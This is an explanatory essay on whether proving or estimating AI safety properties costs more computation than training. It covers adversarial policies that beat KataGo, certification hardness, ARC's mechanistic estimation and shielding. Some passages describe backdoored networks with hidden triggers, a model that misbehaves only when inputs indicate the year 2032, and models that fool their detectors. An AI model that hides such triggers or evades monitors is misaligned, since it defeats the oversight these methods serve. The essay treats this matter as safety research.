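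They also found that adding training data helped little in the worst case. When they increased the training set from 500,000 to 10 million randomly generated games, the share of games in which models trained in the usual way made an illegal move fell from 95 to 67 per cent against an opponent who played random legal moves. Against the opponent who was looking for illegal replies, it fell only from 99.6 to 97.2 per cent. A mask would reduce all four rates to zero.

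No known mask similarly guarantees that a program never loses to a weak player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained other networks solely to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacking networks won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacking networks.

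An early version of the attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues fixed this with what amounts to a second mask, which let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer change the result. They then repeated the attack on the defended program and found a different weakness, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a large ring-shaped group of its stones. The new attacker won 95.7 per cent of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move.

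In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. One trained it on positions that showed the ring attack, one trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds, and one used a different type of network. The defences worked well against attacks the network had already faced, but none withstood newly trained attackers. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute won 81 per cent of its games.

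Another of their attacks exploits the rule against repeated positions. The attacker steers KataGo into giving away two stones in a position where it then needs to recapture, but the rule forbids the recapture, and KataGo loses despite playing only legal moves.

A mask can block illegal moves by applying a quick test from the rules of Go. To block every losing move, it would have to solve the game, because whether a move loses depends on everything that could follow it. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, according to an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite.

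The KataGo results don't show how much compute a proof takes, however, because the property was false of every network that the attackers beat, and a false property can't be proved. The difficulty was getting a network that has the property. The attacks show that finding a failure can take far less compute than training, but a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

### How slack and the method of proof change the cost

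With a mask, the proof doesn't have to cover the network. Where a mask isn't possible, the cost of the proof depends on how tight a bound the developer needs and how the verifier calculates it.

One example is a network with 40 inputs, x₁ to x₄₀, each between −1 and 1. For each input, the network computes ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ), and its output f(x) is the sum of all 80 results. In each pair, one result is zero and the other is the absolute value of xᵢ. So f(x) = |x₁| + … + |x₄₀|, and its true maximum is 40.

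Interval arithmetic, the range calculation from the earlier sections, bounds each ReLU separately. Each can reach 1, so the bound on the sum is 80. One pass therefore proves "f is at most 80". The statement "f is at most 60" is also true, with a slack of 20, but the same pass doesn't prove it.

The verifier can improve the bound by splitting on the sign of an input. If x₁ is positive, ReLU(−x₁) is zero, and if x₁ is negative, ReLU(x₁) is zero. Either way, the pair contributes at most 1 to the bound instead of 2. Each split lowers the bound by 1 and doubles the number of cases. Lowering the bound from 80 to 60 takes 20 splits, which produces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases.

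The table gives the cost for other limits. The last column assumes that each case takes as much computation as two queries, and that the network's training took as much as 10¹¹ queries. (Nobody would need to train this particular network, but the arithmetic is the same for one that did need it.)

| Limit to prove | Slack | Splits | Cases | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
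| 70 | 30 | 10 | 1,024 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 10 | 30 | about 10⁹ | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | about 10¹² | 22 |

The network and its training are the same in every row, yet the ratio varies by a factor of about a trillion. When a proof needs exponentially many cases, a hard behaviour helps very little, because a larger T allows few extra splits. If the developer is willing to spend as much on the proof as on training, 10¹¹ queries are enough for 35 splits, and a behaviour that takes a thousand times as much training allows only 45.

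A better method bounds each ReLU with a straight line. For any x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, because this line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. Similarly, ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add the two bounds, x cancels out and leaves 1. The 40 pairs together therefore can't exceed 40, so a single pass proves the exact maximum. Interval arithmetic fails here because it loses the information that both units in a pair receive the same input, while the straight lines preserve it.

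A verifier that uses the fact that the pairs don't affect each other could split each pair separately and add up the results, which takes 80 small cases instead of 2⁴⁰.

Straight-line bounds fail on other networks. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but straight-line bounds on the two copies give an upper bound of ½, and interval arithmetic gives 1. With 40 such pairs, the straight-line bound is 20 and the interval bound is 40, while the true maximum is still 0.

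So even for a single network, the computation needed for verification depends on the limit and on whether the proof method suits the way the network computes its output. The theorems by Froese and colleagues and by Soltanalian make it very unlikely that any quick method gives a tight bound on every network, however much slack there is. A developer can still choose a method first and then look for a network that suits it.

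### Whether checking is easier than making

A separate forum dispute involved the same freedom to choose. In his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth questioned the common belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one. He thought people get this belief from problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample was the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

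One commenter replied that the difficulty comes from borderline instances. If a buyer asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, anyone can make a 12-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", so the sensible response is to ask for a taller one. The buyer can likewise reject a program that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, and ask for another.

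In the next reply, a commenter objected that this gives too little weight to adversaries. A verifier has to work for all possible inputs, and a supplier who wants to cheat can search for instances that fool both the verifier and the buyer. For example, writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. The commenter who had brought up the sand pile answered that buyers can send back anything that isn't obviously all right, and that a real flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out.

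Two smaller examples from the thread are closer to what a developer of neural networks could do. The first is numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. It is easy to produce such a number, but checking whether a large number chosen by somebody else has this property requires factoring it. If the person who made the number hands over the factors, the check needs only one multiplication and two quick primality tests. The second is websites that have users write in a restricted format such as Markdown because it is hard to verify that a piece of raw HTML is harmless and much easier to verify this for the restricted format.

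The objection about adversaries has less force against a formal proof than against human judgement. A program or network can be so convoluted that nobody finds a proof about it, but a correct checker will not accept a proof of a false statement. A dishonest supplier would therefore have to exploit a mistake in the specification.

Unlike with the sand pile, each network sent back has already used up a training run. If one run in ten gives a network that the verifier can handle, the developer needs ten runs on average, and the overhead ratio is at least 9 before counting the successful proof. Certified training tries to avoid these wasted runs.

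### Properties that nearly always hold but resist proof

Christiano's suggestion that the property might already hold for a random model has a serious difficulty. Even if a property holds for almost every instance, there may be no efficient way to prove it for any particular one.

The standard example is 3SAT with random clauses. A formula might have 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, or 10 clauses per variable. Each clause contains three variables picked at random, each negated with probability 1/2. A clause rules out one of the eight ways of setting its three variables, so a given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8 and satisfies all 1,000 clauses with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. There are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 10³⁰, so the expected number of solutions is about 10⁻²⁸. The chance that the formula has any solution can't be larger than this.

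Somebody who knows how we made the formula can therefore be practically certain, without looking at it, that it is unsatisfiable. This is one attraction of estimating failure rates where no proof is available. But a proof has to be about the formula itself and rule out the remote possibility that this one has a solution.

Resolution is a standard way to prove that a formula has no solution. It combines two clauses into a new one. For example, it derives "b or c" from "a or b" and "not a or c". If it derives an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, the formula is unsatisfiable. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for random formulas of this density, the length of the shortest resolution proof almost always grows exponentially with the number of variables. The result also applies to programs that set variables one at a time and backtrack when they fail, because the record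 of such a search is a resolution proof. A network verifier splits cases in much the same way.

Other methods might do better than resolution. But Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that, when the number of clauses per variable is fixed, no polynomial-time method can recognise most of these formulas as unsatisfiable without sometimes misclassifying a satisfiable one.

*Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) also cites evidence for this. Known limits on a powerful family of relaxations suggest that such proofs are hard to find unless the number of clauses is far above n^1.5, where n is the number of variables. With a million variables, that is a billion clauses, or 1,000 per variable. With 100 variables it is only 1,000 clauses, and a modern computer could handle our example anyway. But at a million variables and 10 clauses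 per variable, a resolution proof is impractically long, even though unsatisfiability is closer to certain, with an expected number of solutions of about 10⁻²⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰.

A wide margin doesn't make the proof easy either. When there are many clauses per variable, even the best assignment satisfies only slightly more than seven eighths of the clauses, but it still seems hard to prove that every assignment fails at least one.

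This carries over to neural networks because the hardness proofs turn each formula into a network that reaches a certain output only if the formula has a solution. Random formulas produce a special kind of random network. Nearly all of these networks stay below that output, but if Feige was right, no efficient method can prove that they do for most of them.

Bandeira and colleagues studied a problem in which the size of the gap is known. The problem has n switches, each up or down, and a random number for every pair of switches. The number is added to the score if the two switches agree and subtracted if they disagree. With suitable scaling, the best possible score approaches about 1.53 as n grows. The largest eigenvalue of the square table, or matrix, of these numbers is an upper bound on the best score, and standard software computes it quickly, in polynomial time. For random matrices,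 this bound is about 2.

A limit of 2.1 is therefore easy to prove for nearly every table. A limit of 1.9 is also true for nearly every table, and it is almost a quarter higher than the best score. But Bandeira and colleagues argued that no polynomial-time method can certify it, or any other fixed limit below 2. Their result depends on a technique for predicting which statistical problems are hard. Researchers believe the technique is reliable for a large class of problems but have not proved it.

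Finding a nearly optimal setting of the switches is feasible, which makes this a certification gap and not just a hard problem. Bandeira and colleagues cite work showing that a polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to 1.53 if a widely believed conjecture in physics holds. In safety testing, this would mean that an attacker could quickly find an input almost as bad as the worst one, but the developer still couldn't prove that nothing much worse exists.

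The argument for the gap depends on hiding a solution. Bandeira and colleagues start with an ordinary random table and alter it, without changing its eigenvalues, so that one setting of the switches scores nearly 2. They give evidence that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered tables from ordinary ones. A certifier must never give a bound that is too low, even for a very unusual table, so its bound on an altered table must be nearly 2 or higher. If it gave a bound of 1.9 on ordinary tables, we could use it to tell the two kinds apart, which the evidence suggests is infeasible. *Average-Case Integrality Gap for Non-Negative Principal Component Analysis* (2020) makes a similar argument for a related problem.

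The same reasoning would apply to backdoors in trained networks. If somebody could hide a harmful trigger in a network so well that no efficient test could distinguish it from clean networks, then no efficient verifier could certify most clean networks either, because its approval would distinguish them from the backdoored one. This holds even if nobody has ever hidden a trigger, since the verifier has to allow for the possibility.

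### Changing the model until a proof exists

In these examples, the formula or table is random, and the verifier has to work with whatever results. A developer has some control over the system to be verified, and the other two senses of "easy" depend on that control.

If the developer may add clauses to the random formula, they can pick any three variables and add all eight clauses that those variables can form with and without negations. Every assignment violates exactly one of the eight, so the new formula can be proved unsatisfiable in a few lines, even though refuting the original may be infeasible. Only 8 of the new formula's 1,008 clauses are added, and the same method works for a formula with a million variables.

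A similar change works for the table of random numbers. If the developer multiplies every entry by 0.94, the largest eigenvalue falls from about 2 to about 1.88, which immediately proves the limit of 1.9. This change is more intrusive than the previous one, because it shrinks every number in the table by 6 per cent, including any that the developer would have preferred to keep. Alternatively, the developer can leave the table alone and accept a limit of 2.1. The added slack helps because the available method can prove a limit of about 2. A slack of almost a quarter wasn't enough at 1.9, so the amount of slack matters less than whether it covers the looseness of the method.

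Christiano's counterexample therefore requires a provable model that still does its job and that the developer can find, not just one that exists nearby. A typical model doesn't have to be provable. In Go, anyone can write the mask for legal moves, and it doesn't weaken the program's play because an illegal move never wins a game.

The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early also weakened its play only slightly. When Wang and colleagues played the defended version against the original, it won 456 games out of 1,000 without search and 461 out of 1,000 with 2,048 positions searched per move, where equal strength would give about 500. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against its attackers, in effect looking for a network near KataGo that met the requirement never to lose to a weak player, but new attackers beat every version they produced.

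## The case for estimating failure rates instead of proving their absence

For some random formulas and tables, a developer can be practically certain that a property holds but have no feasible way to prove it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to estimate how a model behaves on average instead of proving facts about it. In what they call mechanistic estimates, a program deduces this behavior from the model's weights rather than from sampled outputs. They hope that understanding a model in this looser sense would take about as much computation as training it.

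### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple plan for making a model safe. A developer builds a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or harmless, for example by having several AI systems investigate it at length. One program then searches for a distribution of inputs on which catastrophes are likely, while another adjusts the model to make them less likely. Both programs need to know how often the detector fires, and if it fires very rarely, random sampling takes far too long to measure this. (A model smarter than the detector could also fool it, and ARC has a separate, less developed plan for that.)

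Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the model's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model. Measuring how often each condition holds would take about 10⁶ runs, or 3 × 10⁶ for all three. Training on 33 billion examples takes about as much computation as 10¹¹ runs, so sampling would take about ten million times as much computation as training, while measuring the conditions separately would take about 0.003 per cent as much.

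This reduction in work depends entirely on assuming that the conditions are independent. If two of them always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate. A proof would have to rule that out, but a mechanistic estimate may assume independence until someone points out a reason to doubt it. ARC typically builds its estimates from many such assumptions.

Like random testing, a correct estimate of a low failure rate falls short of a worst-case guarantee. ARC's answer is to choose the input distribution carefully. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until its inputs indicate that the year is 2032. A tester who writes fake newspaper articles from 2032 will probably get some detail wrong, so the model will keep behaving well. With a good estimator, the tester could fill in the details at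 random and estimate how often the result triggers the bad behaviour. If six details must be right and each guess is right one time in a thousand, the probability of a convincing article is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would almost never find one, but an estimator might. The tester must still think of a distribution that includes the bad input, which a worst-case proof would not require.

### The matching sampling principle

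ARC compares its methods with random sampling. If we estimate a model's average output from N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so with N = 1/ε² runs it is ε² times the variance. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well in the same time, up to a constant factor, if it also receives a short explanation of the model's structure.

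In symbols, M is an architecture, θ its parameters, π the explanation and G the estimator. The model takes a random input x and a second random input c, called the context. For every M there is a G, and for every θ there is a π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where O means "at most a constant times".
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))], where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x.
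- G is mechanistic.

The context is there to prevent cheating. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could contain the answer. Each context gives a different average, and a short explanation can't contain them all.

The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's working rule is that the estimator may not assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour it has examined. Suppose a model takes a 20-bit input, a first analysis predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs 100 inputs that all give 1. A sampler would report an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would report 100/2²⁰, about 0.0001, because nothing yet justifies predicting a 1 on any other input. If the model really does output 1 every time, ARC expects there to be a short explanation.

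A small circuit shows what such an explanation contributes. The circuit takes three random bits and outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so a calculation that treats them as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because all three bits must be 1. If the explanation includes the fact that x₂ appears in both halves, the estimator can correct the figure without running the circuit.

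The argument for the principle is that if an estimator still does worse than sampling, the explanation must have left out some structure. The principle is therefore hard to refute, because a better explanation might always exist, so the useful evidence comes from cases where somebody has tried to find one.

### Finding the explanation during training

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so the "train and explain" form of the principle also limits how long finding it can take. Under this form, for every training algorithm T that turns a random seed s into parameters θ, there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π, with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)). The seed fixes the initial weights and the random choices of training data. E runs alongside T and adds to the explanation as each update changes the weights.

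Time(T) is the cost of training in the overhead ratio. If E takes as long as T, the overhead ratio for finding the explanation is 1. The developer then uses twice as much computation as training alone would take, which the Alignment Research Center calls an alignment tax of 100 per cent and "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The big-O bound would also allow a ratio of 10, but not one that keeps growing as the training run gets longer. If the conjecture is right, Shah's expectation that the ratio worsens with complexity is wrong for explanations of this kind, though it may still hold for proofs. Each estimate takes further computation, about as much as 1/ε² runs of the model.

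Most cryptographers believe a program can be obscured so thoroughly that reading its code reveals no more than running it does. This would defeat analysis of some networks after training, which is another reason ARC wants to record structure as training adds it.

In this version, the error is averaged over seeds as well as contexts, which makes the standard considerably weaker. Suppose 1/ε² is 10,000 and a typical training run produces a model that fails on 1 per cent of inputs. The variance is then about 0.01, and the allowed average squared error is 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that one run in a million produces a model that fails half the time, and the estimator reports a failure rate of zero for it. The squared error for that model is 0.25, but averaged over a million runs it uses only a quarter of the allowance. The estimator can therefore meet the standard while reporting no failures for the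 model that the developer most needs to catch.

### The cost of a checkable explanation

None of these conditions requires the estimator to check that the explanation is true. In an appendix to *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center concludes that adding this requirement would increase the estimator's running time to O(|θ|/ε² × Time(M_θ)), where |θ| is the number of parameters.

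The extra factor arises because somebody could have chosen the parameters to be misleading. Suppose a model takes 20 bits of input and has 1,000 bits of parameters, and each setting of the parameters gives an unrelated random function with outputs 0 and 1. For nearly every setting, the average output is within 0.002 of 0.5. But somebody who could search all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings for the highest average would find a setting that averages about 0.518. Estimating this average from 1,700 random runs gives a typical error of 0.012.

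If the explanation establishes only that the function is random, a mechanistic estimator has to use 0.5 for every input it hasn't run. To get as close as the sampler, it must run about 350,000 of the roughly one million inputs, 200 times as many as the sampler runs. This multiple grows in proportion to the number of parameter bits. If the explanation instead included the claim that somebody picked the setting with the highest average, the estimator could return 0.518 without running any inputs. But there is no short way to prove that claim, so the estimator would have to use it without proof.

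For a network with a billion parameters and 1/ε² = 10,000, the extra factor raises the number of queries needed for one estimate from 10⁴ to 10¹³. If training took 10¹¹ queries, the estimate takes about 100 times as many. ARC doesn't expect the extra factor to be feasible in practice. So the gap that Shah described also appears in this framework, even though it doesn't require proof.

It reappears in a milder form, though. Developers usually train larger networks on more examples, and if the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the ratio stays at about 100 at every size. How much the factor matters also depends on who needs convincing. A developer who wrote the explaining program and ran it during training has some reason to trust its output, but a regulator who receives only the weights and the explanation has much less.

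### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's most complete result is about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. MLPs are plain layered networks like the ReLU networks discussed earlier. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve).

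Cumulant propagation carries a statistical summary of the signals through the network instead of the signals themselves. The first-order cumulants are the units' averages, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, which measure how much each unit varies and how much pairs of units vary together. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one.

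At the input, every average is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. When a layer takes a weighted sum of signals, the method calculates the new cumulants by multiplying the old ones with the weights. For example, if z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and the two inputs are independent with variance 1, then z has variance 3² + 4² = 25. The ReLU is harder, so the method replaces it with a polynomial that fits it well where the signal is likely to be, and calculates the cumulants of the result. It drops cumulants above a chosen order, with some exceptions, and moves on to the next layer. The average at the output is the estimate.

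For a single ReLU whose input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 random samples would typically give an error of about 0.006. In a wide random network, each unit's input is the sum of many small contributions, so it is nearly Gaussian and a few orders of cumulants describe it well.

With n units per layer, one run takes about n² operations per layer, because each unit takes input from n others. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², so it takes time of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their method takes time of order n/ε², which is n times less. The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers as the width grows, and the error is an average over random weights. It assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU,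 although they believe the proof can be extended. It also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². At width 256, sampling would need roughly 65,000 runs to reach that accuracy. For less precise estimates, they proved only that the method matches sampling.

They then tested it on ReLU networks with 4 hidden layers of width 256. The best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth as many operations. The advantage was even larger for rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30 per cent. That many samples would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including such an event at all.

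These savings are in arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the programs often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. It was around a factor of 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with 4. With 8, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. ARC has since invited the public to work on deeper networks in a contest with cash prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced a move from 8 layers to 32 at the same width.

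The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on other random problems, including counting the solutions of random 3SAT formulas. These problems also have no learned parameters, so the estimator needs no explanation and the results don't test whether E can keep up with T.

### Results on trained networks

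Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, and a method that keeps only the low orders will miss them. The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. In the inductive step, an explanation of the network would list the high-order cumulants that matter and would be adjusted slightly after each training update. Nobody has yet worked out how to do this in general.

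Hilton describes an earlier experiment on trained transformer language models with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The task was to estimate how often a model's top prediction would be a particular rare token, such as "tree", with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on the models' internals ran a set of inputs, split each final internal state into two parts, and recombined parts from different runs as if the parts were independent. It beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to produce the event and then corrects the estimate for that selection.

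Much smaller networks provide the clearest evidence against the hope that explaining a network takes no more resources than training it. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. In the family ARC has studied longest, each network reads a list of numbers one at a time and must report the position of the second largest.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has 10 parameters, takes a list of two numbers and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. Its output is linear within each of a few regions, so ARC could check the regions one by one and calculate the error rate in a few operations. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC roughly matched sampling on this network by using approximate symmetries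 to reduce the number of cases. It is the largest model ARC believes it more or less understands.

The next network has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It has too many regions to check separately. ARC worked out that 5 of its 16 hidden units approximately track the largest number seen so far, in some cases leaving out one position. Most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC couldn't turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the network's accuracy, but it did use the idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that is right 99 per cent of the time.

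Estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy by sampling is trivial by comparison. Testing it on ten thousand random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would still consider it "a major research breakthrough" if a mechanistic method matched sampling on this network.

That still seems to have been the position in the summer of 2026. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A reader replied, claiming to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights, but the code is private and there seems to be no independent confirmation. The reported figure agrees with a sampled one to six decimal places. An estimate from even a billion random lists would typically differ from the exact accuracy by several units in the sixth place, so the two figures may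 come from the same sample.

Christiano describes ARC's agenda as a bet that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and a second bet that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely true but puts the second at "less than 50-50". The second bet is close to a claim about the overhead ratio, with explanations in place of proofs. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also wrote that ARC is prepared to drop any method that scales worse than training.

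### Surprising properties and properties that hold by default

The first bet comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 per cent, mathematicians would look for an explanation.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. In a reversible circuit, no two inputs give the same output. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also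 ends in ten zeros. We would then expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program can check explanations of this property. For every circuit that has the property, the program accepts some explanation of polynomial length. For 99 per cent of random circuits, it accepts no explanation. If the 99 were 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to the unlikely claim that NP = co-NP. Because of the remaining 1 per cent, an accepted explanation, unlike a proof, does not guarantee that the circuit has the property.

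Neyman gives an example of how much weaker an explanation can be. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Now only 2ⁿ scrambled inputs matter, each with a chance of 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that the property holds is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The program has to accept this explanation because some of these circuits have the property, even though about 63 per cent don't.

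The principle applies only to properties that would be surprising without an explanation. Christiano's example of an easy property, one that a random model already has, is unsurprising. Such a property may hold only because it was likely, as with random 3SAT formulas that have no solution, and then a short proof may not exist. Estimation doesn't require a reason here, because the estimator's default calculation already predicts that the property holds. If the property failed much more often than predicted, that would be surprising, and by the principle the failures would have an explanation.

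This would not catch every failure, because a single bad input could occur by accident and have no explanation. But the malign failures that Christiano wanted to rule out are unlikely to be accidents, since they require the network to contain machinery for pursuing the wrong goal. An estimator that could account for everything training adds to a network might detect such machinery before it became active. ARC has not managed to account for what training added to the 432-parameter network, even with access to the finished weights.

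## The case for verifying filters, outputs and code instead of the trained network

Proofs about a network and mechanistic estimates of its behavior both require analyzing its weights. Some researchers would rather prove things about the software that the network's outputs pass through before they take effect, such as the mask that keeps a Go program's moves legal. If this approach extends to safety, the effort a proof takes no longer depends on how much the network was trained.

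*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) takes this position furthest. It argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and that inexpensive and very reliable hardware can check a proof. People could therefore require even an inscrutable AI system to prove that each action it recommends is safe, and rely on the proof without trusting the system.

### A filter that replaces unsafe actions

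In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a program called a shield, which either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. They compute the shield before training, so it protects the agent both during and after training. To do this, they need a safety specification, such as "the tank never holds less than one litre", and a rough model of the environment with a finite number of states.

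One of their examples is a car heading towards a cliff. The shield has to make the car brake long before it reaches the edge, so it must plan ahead. To use invented numbers, suppose the car is at most 100 metres from the edge and moves at a whole number of metres per second, from 0 to 10. Each second it speeds up by 1, holds its speed or brakes by 1, and then travels as many metres as its new speed. Whenever it moves, a slippery road may carry it one metre further. This model has 100 × 11 = 1,100 states. Each state has three actions and two possible road conditions, which gives 6,600 transitions.

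The program that builds the shield treats the road as an opponent:

1. It marks the edge and everything beyond it as unsafe.
2. It marks every state in which, whatever the car does, the road can carry it into a marked state.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing new gets marked.

From every unmarked state, the car has at least one action that keeps it out of the marked states. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 metres to brake, and the road can add 9 more, so it has to be at least 55 metres from the edge. At 9 metres per second, it has to be at least 45 metres away. Suppose it is 60 metres away at 9 metres per second and the agent chooses to speed up. The car could then be only 49 metres away at 10 metres per second, so the shield blocks the action. If the agent holds its speed, the car is still at least 50 metres away, so the shield allows it.

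Each pass but the last marks at least one new state, so the computation takes at most about 7 million look-ups. That is less work than a single network query that uses 10⁹ operations. The number of look-ups doesn't depend on how much training the agent needed or whether anyone understands its weights. As *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the guarantee applies to the agent and the shield together.

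The computation a shield requires depends on the environment instead. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, it grows with the complexity of the specification and of the rough model, which can omit anything irrelevant to the specification. But if the shield must track four such cars, there are 1,100⁴ states, or about 1.5 × 10¹². With eight cars there are about 2 × 10²⁴ states, far more than the 10²⁰ operations in our example training run. Shah's worry about complex environments therefore applies to shields too, unless somebody finds a simpler model that still covers the danger.

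### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of such arrangements. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- A world model describes what would happen as a result of each output.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
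- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

In the car example, the table of transitions is the world model, staying short of the edge is the specification, and the marking procedure is the verifier. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. The definition does not require the AI system to be interpretable or developed in a particular way.

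Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that developers can reuse a specification and a method of verification across many systems, whereas they have to rerun a thorough set of tests for each new model. If developing the specification and method takes the equivalent of 10²⁰ operations and a hundred systems use them, each system's share is 10¹⁸ operations.

A filter that can only refuse isn't always enough, because nobody can safely switch off a car's controller on a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period at a time, so that each proof covers fewer steps. They admit even fairly simple guarantees about software currently take a lot of highly specialised labour, and they hope AI systems will do most of it.

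### Making the producer supply the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro credit the idea of proof-carrying code to George Necula's 1998 thesis. A user who wants to run a stranger's program states a safety requirement. The stranger delivers the program with a proof that it meets the requirement, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program.

Suppose a program must never read outside a list of 100 entries, numbered 0 to 99. It starts a counter i at 0. While i is below 100, it reads entry i and then adds 1 to i. The producer supplies the statement "i is never negative". The checker confirms that the statement is true at the start, that adding 1 keeps it true, and that the statement and the test "i is below 100" together guarantee that entry i exists. These three checks cover every run of the program, whatever the list contains. If somebody changes the program before it reaches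 the checker, the checker rejects it unless the proof still works for the changed version.

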